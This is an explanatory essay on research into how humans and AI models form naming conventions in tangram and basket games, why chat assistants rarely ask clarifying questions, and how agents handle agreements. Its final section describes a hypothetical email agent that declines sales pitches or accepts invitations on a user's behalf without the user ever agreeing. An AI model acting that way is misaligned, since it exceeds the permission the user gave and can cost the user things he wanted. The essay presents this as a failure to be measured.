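But they may have needed very little understanding to do this. A model can refer back to everything in the conversation so far, and the directors reused much of their earlier wording. The matcher could therefore succeed as follows:

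1. Compare the new description with all the earlier ones.
2. Find the one that shares the most words with it.
3. Choose the figure that turned out to be the right answer that time.

The model wouldn't have to see why the description fits. A person can't easily use this method, because few people can remember ten descriptions of 56 words each. People can remember a short name like "the ice skater", but only if the director settles on it.

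The way partners reused descriptions also fits this explanation. They generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. But when an AI director was paired with a human matcher, the director's wording did not clearly depend on whether its last description had worked. As in the basket game, the model was worse at keeping a good description when its partner was a person.

### Why the results for pairs of models differ

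In both experiments, models didn't shorten their descriptions unless somebody told them to. Accuracy fell to 77% in one experiment and rose to 99% in the other. The games differed in many ways that could explain the difference in accuracy.

| | Basket game | Tangram game |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Fixed | Alternating |
| Feedback | After each round of 12 | After each figure |
| Order | Director had to keep the right order | The program showed one figure at a time |
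| Conversation | Free | One description, then a choice |
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, reasoning low |

Feedback after each figure lets a matcher learn immediately which description belongs to which figure, and a director who gets one figure at a time can't lose her place. Alternating roles may help too, because each partner sees how the other describes the figures.

Reasoning may also matter. Zeng and colleagues ran a few more basket games with reasoning turned on. In the last round, the pairs placed 92%, 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly with low, medium and high reasoning, compared with an average of 77% without it. The researchers saw no sign of growing common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But these pairs had started with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right, so they had little room to improve. More interestingly, they didn't get clearly worse. This is only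 a hint, though, because the researchers ran just one or two games in each condition.

In June 2026, members of both teams published a joint rerun, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They had pairs of identical models play 40 basket games of five rounds each, using GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5, and compared implicit and explicit instructions. In the implicit version, which followed the original basket study, they told the director to be "concise but informative". The explicit version, like a prompt from the tangram study, required descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and only one or two words in later rounds.

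| Model | Words per round, implicit instructions | Words per round, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | About 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | About 173 |

With explicit instructions, GPT-5.5 ended up using fewer than three words per basket, with names like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and got 97.5% right in the last round. GPT-5.2 got 92.5% right. Short names could still fail when they fitted several baskets, as "dark round basket" did.

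The style of the instructions doesn't explain why the earlier studies disagreed, although the researchers conclude that it does. It explains the length of the descriptions, but the earlier studies hardly disagreed about length. Accuracy was high in the rerun with both sets of instructions, even though the roles were fixed and the model still had to keep the baskets in order, so something else must have caused the drop to 77%.

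There are two likely causes. In the original study, the model no longer had the pictures from earlier rounds, so it couldn't check which basket an old description had referred to. Its instructions also stated that feedback from previous rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although only the order of the baskets had changed. A model that took this literally had good reason not to rely on old names. In the rerun, the researchers supplied the old pictures and told the model that the baskets were the same. They made both changes in all 40 games, so the rerun doesn't show which one helped. But it does suggest that the original result reflects the information the model was given more than the ability of two models to learn to understand each other.

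The finding about length is better supported. The instruction "Be concise but informative" is close to Grice's maxim of quantity. People who follow the maxim say less as their partner comes to know more, without needing this explained. The models were given this instruction in writing but did not apply it that way, although they could easily produce short names when told to. The researchers caution that the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the answer format, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole difference.

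Other models have shown the same weakness. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a study by Zhao and Conwell that tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 12 tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of models showed no comparable improvement.

All of these models now have stronger successors. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of the experiments described here, and it played only with copies of itself. The results for mixed human-AI pairs, which matter most to people who use AI, come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Repeating the experiment with human partners and a current model would be more useful than repeating it with two models.

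### Short descriptions that still don't work

Mixed pairs might fail simply because the model writes too much. To test this, Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They tried the prompt in games between two copies of the model until the descriptions resembled human ones. For example, one description began as "leaping dancer" with a list of body parts and ended as just "leaping dancer".

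Of the 142 people who played the tangram game in a second experiment, 64 played in 32 human pairs, 39 played with an AI given the original prompt, and 39 with an AI given the humanlike prompt. The humanlike prompt made descriptions in human-AI pairs about as short as those in human pairs. It also raised accuracy a little (p = 0.04), but human-AI pairs still made clearly more mistakes than human pairs, and the partners' descriptions of the same figure still shared fewer words from one block of turns to the next. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt used short names and did very well.

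When the AI partner had the humanlike prompt, 59% of people thought it was a person, compared with 12% when it had the original prompt. A user could therefore have an AI partner that sounds human but still misunderstands them more often than a real person would.

The researchers suggest that people and models see the figures differently. They had another model sort the descriptions from the first experiment. It found that 68% of the descriptions from human pairs used only an analogy, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those from two copies of GPT-5. The rest of GPT-5's descriptions mentioned shapes such as triangles and squares, with or without an analogy. Geometry is a poor way to tell tangrams apart because every tangram consists of the same seven pieces. A person has to work out where each piece goes before she can see which figure the model means.

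In the second experiment, 53% of descriptions written with the humanlike prompt were analogies and only 12% were purely geometric, which is close to the human pattern. If geometric descriptions had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen much more. An analogy helps only if the partner can see it too. If the matcher thinks the figure looks like a man carrying a tray, she will choose the wrong one when given the description "leaping dancer". Jones and his colleagues therefore think that partners need some shared way of interpreting what they see before they can build a convention on it.

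A simpler possibility is that models are bad at recognising these figures. Bingham tested six models that match text with images. Each was given the first thing a human director had typed about a tangram and had to pick that tangram out of 12. The models were right 15% to 39% of the time, whereas people were right nearly 80% of the time. These models are much simpler than GPT-5, so their scores are little guide to how well GPT-5 sees. A program with no trained vision did as well as the best of the six by searching the web for pictures of whatever the director had mentioned and comparing their outlines with the tangrams. Bingham concludes that a program doesn't need trained vision for this task if it has suitable pictures to compare.

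### Who gives way in a mixed group?

Even if people prefer analogies and models prefer geometry, they can still agree if one side adopts the other's way of describing shapes. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which side does this. The members of a group described the same tangram for 40 rounds, with a different random partner each time. After each round, they saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Some members were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a Chinese vision-language model.

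| Share of AI members | How similar the final descriptions were, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% more |
| 33% | 23% less |
| 50% | 15% less |
| 75% | Slightly more |

When a group had only a few AI members, they apparently adapted to the people and made agreement easier. When AI members made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted, and agreement was harder. When they were the majority, the group agreed again, but on descriptions in the models' style. Analogies made up about 80% of the expressions in the mostly human group's final descriptions, where "rabbit" was a common word, but 5% in the mostly AI group's, where words like "triangle" and "square" were common. Whenever models made up a third or more of the group, people moved further towards the models' way of describing things than the models moved towards theirs.

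This supports the idea that analogies and geometry get in each other's way. It also shows that people can learn to talk like the models, so the difference isn't fixed. However, group members only had to write similar descriptions, not find a tangram from them. "An asymmetrical shape made of triangles" would score well even though it fits nearly every tangram. The groups with 12.5% AI members included only three models in total, which suggests a single group of 24, so chance may explain some of the differences. The drop at one-third also disappeared when the researchers used a smaller model from the same family, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

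### Does like understand like among people?

The full title of the tangram study ends with the remark that people and models learn to form conventions, "just not with each other". In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic himself, made a similar suggestion about autistic and non-autistic people, which he called the *double empathy problem*. Psychologists had usually explained misunderstandings between the two groups by a deficit in autistic people. Milton argued that the difficulty goes both ways, because people with very different experiences of the world find it hard to understand each other. The comparison concerns only whether two competent partners understand each other less well when they come from different groups, and doesn't imply that autistic people are similar to machines.

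Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this with a version of the game of telephone, described in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). People passed a story along a chain. Some chains were made up of autistic people, some of non-autistic people, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved about as many details as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost details faster, and their members felt less rapport with each other.

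These results became well known, but they came from a small experiment. It had 72 participants, 24 for each type of chain, according to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*. Each chain had eight people, so there were only three chains of each type. A mistake near the beginning of a chain affects everyone after it, so one forgetful person could greatly affect the result.

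Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They announced their predictions and methods in advance and planned 54 chains of six people, each passing on one fictional and one factual text. As in the first study, autistic and non-autistic chains did not differ significantly overall in how much they passed on. But this time, mixed chains did just as well. A model with no difference between types of chain fitted the data better than one with a difference, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional text and 125 for the factual one.

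Chains of autistic people lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than chains of non-autistic people, which went against both predictions. This difference didn't appear with the factual text.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used a visual task in which people showed each other how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The type of chain, mixed or not, again made no difference to how much of the shape survived. But the 310 participants seem to have been almost entirely the same people as in the larger story experiment, so this isn't a second independent sample.

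Rapport followed a different pattern in the larger story experiment. Storytellers felt more rapport in non-autistic chains than in autistic or mixed ones, and listeners felt more in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones. So people may find a conversation less comfortable but still understand just as much of it.

Crompton and her colleagues think the greater variety of people in the new study may have hidden an effect of autism, since partners also differed in things like age and ethnicity. The autistic participants were also younger, and may have tried harder to hide their autistic traits. Both are possible, but the simplest explanation is that chance caused some or all of the penalty in the first study.

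Retelling a story is also easier than naming tangrams in one way: the listener only has to remember existing words, while tangram partners have to find a new name they both accept. The larger study therefore doesn't show that autistic and non-autistic people understand each other equally well in all conversations, and the researchers note that everyday talk involves more back-and-forth. But it weakens the best-known human example of similar people understanding each other better. Differences between partners don't always make communication worse, so researchers who blame the failures of mixed human-AI pairs on a difference in perspective have to show which difference matters.

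In the extra basket games run by Zeng and colleagues, pairs made up of GPT-5.2 and another company's model ended with lower accuracy than two copies of GPT-5.2, which ended at 77%. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50%, whichever model was the director. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 25% to 8% when Claude was the matcher and rose from 33% to 63% when Claude was the director. But there were at most two games of each kind, and scores as low as 25% in the first round may mean that one of the models had trouble with the game itself.

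### Agreement without a shared history

Two copies of a model may use the same words without having agreed on them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to test this. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with recordings of 42 human pairs who had played a game with 20 coloured tangram pieces. In both groups, partners used many of the same words. To find out whether this came from playing together, the researchers created artificial pairs:

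1. They took a round in which one pair described a particular piece.
2. They looked for a round in which a different pair described the same piece at a similar stage of their game.
3. They combined the words of one player from each pair, as if the two had been partners.

The players in each artificial pair had both practiced with the piece, but not with each other. If partners use the same words because of their shared history, the overlap should be much lower in these pairs.

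Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the partner were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among the models, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds, but apparently not because they had agreed on wording with a particular partner, since any other copy of GPT-5 would probably have described a piece in much the same way.

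The test is less decisive than it looks. The models wrote nearly 60 words per turn, compared with about 7 for people. Two 60-word descriptions will nearly always share some words, so this measure could hardly have detected pacts even if the models had formed them. The models also had fewer chances to form pacts. Their games ended as soon as the director gave away the label of a piece, and each piece came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 in the human games. Wang and her colleagues reply that people already shortened their descriptions the second time a piece came up, while the models hardly did.

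It would be better to run the same test on the short names that models produce when told to be brief. If two copies of GPT-5.5 settle on "bunny red eye" and another two copies settle on "pink ears" for the same basket, each pair has agreed on a name that an outsider couldn't have guessed. If both pairs settle on "bunny red eye", the name comes from the model rather than the conversation.

A model that relies on descriptions any copy of itself would produce can do well when paired with another copy, but still have no way to adjust when paired with a person who sees the figure differently.

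### Training a model to shorten its descriptions

Speaking takes effort, which gives people a reason to be brief. Jones and his colleagues suggest that the model's descriptions are long because it has no comparable reason. If they are right, training that penalizes a model for each word it uses should help shorten them.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tried this with Gemma 3, a fairly small model from Google. They had a speaker model and a listener model play with sets of four pictures, each of which came up five times. For each turn, the training worked like this:

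1. The speaker model produced four different descriptions of the target.
2. The listener model made a guess for each one.
3. The researchers picked the shortest description that led to a correct guess. Call it *u*\*.
4. They trained the speaker to prefer *u*\* to every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

With this procedure, the model can learn to build on earlier turns without being told to repeat itself or to shorten a description over time, because a short description is more likely to work if the listener has seen a similar one before.

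The trained model then played with people, who tried to pick the right picture. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter during a game, and people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to it than to models without this training.

Both parts of the goal were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only success, the messages became 7% *longer* over a game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance. (An earlier method by Hua and colleagues used examples of repeated references from television scripts and also made models shorten their messages.)

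These results show that a model can form conventions that people understand without having lived a human life. They also fit the idea that partners need a similar way of seeing. At first, Gemma couldn't give different tangrams distinct descriptions, so before it could play the game, the researchers had to train the part that processes images on descriptions written by people. The model had therefore learned from people what the figures might look like before it learned to shorten its descriptions by playing with another model.

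The game was easier than the ones in which mixed pairs failed. It had four pictures instead of ten or twelve, and the model was always the speaker. The person could only click on a picture, and could not suggest a better name or ask what the model meant.

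## Chat assistants that answer without checking what was meant

In a chat, the user and the assistant can each ask what the other meant, but the assistant seldom does. Suppose a user uploads a twelve-page report and types, "Make this report shorter for my boss." The sentence leaves several things open:

| What is unclear | Some possibilities |
|---|---|
| How much shorter | Ten pages, one page, or three lines in an email |
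| What the boss will do with it | Make a decision, keep informed, or check the user's work |
| What has to stay in | The figures, the budget request, the warnings |
| What to produce | The same report with cuts, or a new summary |

The first, second and fourth rows alone allow 18 combinations. A colleague could rule out most of them without asking, because she knows the boss and has seen what happens to long reports. If she asked anything, she might ask whether the boss has to decide something or only wants to be informed. The answer would rule out many of the remaining combinations, since a boss who has to approve a budget, for example, needs to see it.

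A chat assistant typically picks one interpretation of the user's instructions and immediately writes a complete summary, perhaps offering at the end to change it. The user has to read the summary to find out which interpretation the assistant picked. If the summary leaves out the budget request, he may not notice.

### Fewer questions than people ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and language models check their understanding. It counted three *grounding acts*: clarification requests, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

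The researchers used 300 typed conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English, or tried to persuade them to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message instead, so the model had the same context as the person.

The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of people's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. People asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, while the model never did. In the English lessons, though, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers.

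People also rarely asked for clarification, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. The timing of the questions matters more. Shaikh and his colleagues also measured how closely the placement of the model's grounding acts matched people's. For clarification requests, the match was about as close as chance would produce.

### Why a full answer beats a question

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good replies, and then on preferences. Preference training works roughly like this:

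1. The model produces several replies to the same message.
2. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one.
3. The developers adjust the model to make replies like that one more likely.

Suppose the rater sees two replies to the request about the report. One is a tidy summary, and the other asks whether the boss has to make a decision. The summary looks useful, while the question would help only in the next turn, which the rater doesn't see. The rater also doesn't know what the user wanted, so they can't tell that the summary left out the wrong things.

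Shaikh and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of an AI rater's preferences. They found that 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This suggests that the rater marked replies down for asking questions, but doesn't prove it, since the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Training on good replies had no clear effect on when it used grounding acts. The longer they trained it on preferences, the less its grounding acts coincided with people's.

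But preference training reduced the number of grounding acts less than the researchers' summary suggests. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of Mistral's messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Requests for clarification stayed below 1%. In another family of models, which had trained on people's preferences, grounding acts became 7% or 12% rarer, depending on the method. So preference training probably makes the problem worse, but requests for clarification were already rare in these models.

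Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. When told to, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, far more than people did, but the timing of those questions improved little.

### What happens in real conversations

Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at how people really use chat assistants. They analysed about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. A language model sorted the messages into these categories:

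| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Moving forward | Giving the expected next reply, acknowledging, asking a follow-up question |
| Dealing with uncertainty | Asking for or giving clarification, or answering more than the other party asked for |
| Dealing with a failure | Correcting a misunderstanding, rewording a request, or starting again in a new chat |

The researchers' main result is that AI assistants clarified in 2% of turns, compared with 6% for users, and asked follow-up questions about a sixteenth as often as users did. But users have different reasons to ask, and when a person played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The clarification estimates are shaky too, because only seven of the 108 messages that the researchers labelled by hand to check the sorting were clarifications.

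Human and AI assistants differed much more in other ways. AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and in 3% with human ones. MultiWOZ covers a narrower range of requests, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

Failures also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns signalled a failure, but after a turn that did, the next one did too 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 8% and 32%. One misunderstanding may cause the next, but a difficult request or a demanding user could also explain the pattern.

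### A test of when to ask

In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. To choose the requests, they trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, how the user would continue after the assistant's reply, then selected requests for which it had predicted correctly and with high confidence. In the test, the assistant should ask for clarification if the user went on to correct or clarify something, ask a follow-up question if the user built on the answer, and simply answer if the user did neither.

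Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got 23% right on average. They answered in 96% of the cases that called for an answer, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the cases that called for one. A program that never asked anything would have scored 24%, so the models' scores mostly reflect their failure to ask.

The researchers tried to fix this by using a predictor to decide when to instruct the model to ask what the user meant. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the test, from 24% to 54%. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because a predictor of the same kind had also chosen the test questions. On ordinary requests, such predictors were only slightly better than guessing.

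The benchmark's standard for a correct answer is also debatable. In the benchmark, the correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is to ask for clarification, but many users would rather have a list of common causes and work out for themselves which one fits.

### When the details arrive one at a time

If an assistant doesn't ask, the user can still add the missing details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They cut each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asked how long a boy named Jay would need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes.

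In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The hourly rate, the target and the melting come in separate messages. Until the user mentions the melting, three hours looks right. After that, the model has to account for the eight snowballs that melt every hour, which leaves Jay with 12 more each hour, so he needs five hours.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, with another model playing the user. They also gave each model all the pieces in a single list, to check that cutting up the instructions hadn't lost information. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, got these results:

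| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Writing a database query | 93% | 87% | 46% |
| Giving commands to other software | 95% | 99% | 63% |
| Solving a word problem | 92% | 90% | 71% |

Across all models and six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points.

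Laban and his colleagues think the main reason is that models answer too early. They fill in the missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answer when the real details arrive. Another result supports this. When the user repeated all the details in a final message, GPT-4o scored 77%, up from 59% without the repetition. It scored 91% when it got the same details in a single list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o had the same information by the end whether it scored 77% or 91%, so the earlier conversation must have got in the way.

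The experiment is weaker evidence on whether questions would have helped. The simulated user gave at most one new detail per message, so a model that asked for everything at once couldn't get it. The models also couldn't know that more details were coming. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argued in a reply, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), that the models could do the tasks but misjudged what the user intended, and that closing this gap recovered much of the loss.

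Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to handle instructions given in stages, using the models' own answers to the complete instructions. With instructions in stages, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their score on complete instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look things up in documents and found that most lost accuracy over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of it, so the loss is not inevitable.

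Users who change their minds are harder to follow than users who only add details. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, in conversations where the user revised the request. Most of the models did worse than on single requests, by up to about 30%.

### What people expect a chatbot to share with them

Users could avoid much of this by stating everything at the start, but they would have to know what the assistant lacks. *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025) studied what people take for granted by having 32 Hungarian university students chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days.

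The students assumed the chatbot knew about things in the world, such as television series, and they were usually right. Many also expected it to understand idioms and irony. One asked it, "Cat got your tongue?", and it answered that it was very angry with its cat. The student thought this was a joke until the chatbot kept talking about the cat.

Some students also expected the chatbot to remember them. Nine of the 32 began the second day by referring to the first, for example by asking how nursing school was going. Others tested it before assuming anything, and one student's first message asked if it knew what a whale was. On each day, at least 21 students left without saying goodbye, often after the chatbot had contradicted itself or missed the point.

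The instructions to introduce themselves and get to know the chatbot encouraged students to treat it like a person. BlenderBot was also much weaker than today's assistants, which understand common idioms. But people may assume that an assistant that writes fluently knows even more, including things it can't know, such as what their boss is like.

People who use AI for their work leave things out too. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had asked an AI research tool and then reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final version included information missing from the first. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or place (45%), or a precise technical term (37%). They seem to have realized what they had left out when they saw an unsuitable answer.

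### Do newer models ask better questions?

Su and Cardie (2026) report in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models can often tell a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer one, they nearly always do so without checking what was meant. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. So at least part of the problem is that models don't act on ambiguity they can detect.

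Wen and colleagues found a similar tendency in *deep research agents*, which search for sources and write long reports. They removed details from the questions in three standard tests and gave the altered questions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. All three most often answered without any sign of having noticed the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

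The agents' reports covered less of what the full question had asked for, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. A user may therefore get a well-sourced answer to a different question. Stating an assumption didn't prevent this. Reports that stated one often lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the question was vague, perhaps because agents mainly noticed the vaguest questions.

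Programmers have a strong reason to want coding agents to ask better questions, because an agent can spend a long time building the wrong thing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real software problems. Letting agents ask a simulated user about the missing details improved results by up to 74%, but the models struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones.

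The benefit of getting an answer depends on what was unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents who received the information they asked for would complete about 15 percentage points more of the work when the goal was unclear, and eight points more when background information was unclear. When a restriction was unclear, they would complete only about one point more, but they would break fewer restrictions.

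Some recent tests measure the quality of agents' questions but can't show whether agents would ask on their own initiative. *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires the agent to question a simulated client before it writes any software, and instructs it to clear up critical details. *ClarEval* (2026) also tells agents to ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, on complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. The data are Anthropic's own and don't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions.

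Current training methods can also teach models when to ask. The method in *CLEAT* (2026) produced an agent that asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions in one test. It decided correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. But in several of the 2026 tests, models still answered by default. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

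### The case against more questions

People often don't ask what was meant either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one player told another what to build. When it was unclear which object the first player meant, the builder rarely asked and usually guessed. Language models sometimes asked in the same situations.

Guessing can be a good strategy because the user's reaction to a draft also gives the assistant information. The author of the report may not know how short he wants it until he sees a one-page version and notices that the budget is missing. Directors in the naming game similarly offered an imperfect description and let the matcher improve it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that counts the user's likely corrections as part of the value of acting.

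An assistant may also be able to find the answer without asking. If the user has uploaded three earlier summaries for the same boss, the assistant can infer the right length from them. Memory of past conversations can help in the same way, as long as the user really did agree to what the assistant remembers.

Questions also take time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted while working on a system's architecture or security needed 30 to 60 minutes. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), extra questions in software work can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they bring in irrelevant information.

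Users nevertheless tend to like being asked. In user studies for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), they strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people that being asked a question can make users less careful. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some answers broke a stated requirement, for example by suggesting installation in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one.

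The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, while the others spent 81 seconds, and they accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. Answering questions thus made people more confident that they had been understood, much as being married did in the game with ambiguous phrases.

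Some of the difference in acceptance has a harmless explanation. When the assistant asked no questions, it picked the preferences at random, so people had more reasons to ask for changes. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they noticed the mistakes. The clearest sign of a problem is that people who had answered questions named the mistake in 37% of cases when it was in a part of the answer that no question had covered, but in only 23% when a question had covered that part.

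### When a question pays

An assistant can compare the cost of asking with the cost of guessing. Let *p* be the probability that its best guess is wrong, *L* the time the user loses if it is, and *q* the time that a question costs him. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

*p* × *L* > *q*

The table applies this to four cases. The numbers are invented, except that the 12 minutes for an interruption fall within the range for developers fixing bugs.

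| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *q* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the report while the user waits | 0.4 | 3 min | 1.2 min | 0.5 min | Ask |
| The same, with three earlier summaries to go by | 0.1 | 3 min | 0.3 min | 0.5 min | Guess |
| A small bug fix while the developer is busy | 0.2 | 20 min | 4 min | 12 min | Guess |
| A large change to the software while the developer is busy | 0.2 | 120 min | 24 min | 12 min | Ask |

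In the last two rows, the assistant is equally unsure, but the large change takes six times as much work to redo. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would treat these two cases alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues made the same objection to fixed thresholds in *Value of Information* (2026). They had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. This worked at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and booking flights.

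The answer to a question may not settle everything. If asking about the boss's decision would prevent only half of the wrong guesses in the first row, asking saves 0.6 minutes, only slightly more than the half minute it takes.

Users also lose time if a question leads them to check the answer less carefully. Suppose one answer in ten contains an unrelated mistake, and a user who accepts it loses an hour. If a question raises the share of such mistakes that users accept from 39% to 52%, as in the experiment with smart locks, users lose another 0.1 × 0.13 × 60 minutes, or about 0.8 minutes on average. The question in the first row would then take up 1.3 minutes and save at most 1.2.

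Timing also affects how much a question helps. A question asked before the agent starts a long job can save all the work that depends on the answer, but one asked near the end can save only the work that remains. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of when information is worth acquiring all predict this effect, but that few researchers had measured it in AI agents.

The hardest number for an assistant to estimate is *p*, the chance that its guess is wrong. A person who has worked for several bosses knows that "shorter" can mean very different things. The research agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap in the question were in effect treating *p* as zero. If *p* is zero, asking is never worthwhile, even when a wrong guess would waste a week of the user's time.

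## AI agents that act on agreements nobody made

Suppose an AI agent that handles a man's email offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking him first. He asks about something else without answering. Weeks later another pitch arrives, and the agent declines it. He never agreed to this, and he may not find out until he misses a deal he wanted.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish an agent's memory of facts about the user, such as that he dislikes sales pitches, from its memory of what the two of them have agreed. The user's dislike of sales pitches doesn't give the agent permission to turn them down for him. *Grounding awareness* is the paper's term for the ability to keep track of what the user has agreed to and to act only on that.

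In a single chat, a model can look back at everything the user wrote. An agent that works for someone for months usually writes itself short notes and retrieves a few of them when a new request comes in. Suppose the agent suggests declining sales pitches and the user never replies. If the agent's note reads "User wants sales pitches declined", it can no longer tell that the user never agreed. Chen and colleagues reviewed 34 existing tests of how models use past conversations and found none that checked for this mistake across sessions.

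### The same history with and without a yes

They therefore built their own test from 160 scenarios. In one, the agent accepts an invitation for the user and adds that it will accept all future invitations whenever the calendar is free. The conversation then continues in one of five ways:

- The user agrees and makes it the default.
- The user ignores the offer and asks, "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?"
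- The user agrees, but only for friends from a painting class.
- The user agrees and later changes the arrangement.
- The agent never makes the offer.

Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent should accept directly in the first case and ask in the second. There are 800 test cases, made up of 160 scenarios with five versions each, set in invented histories of 18 sessions. The final request is always the same.

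The main score depends on pairs of histories that differ only in whether the user accepted the offer or ignored it. The agent gets a point for a pair only if it handles both histories correctly.

| Agent | User accepted (should act) | User ignored (should ask) | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Tells the two apart | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

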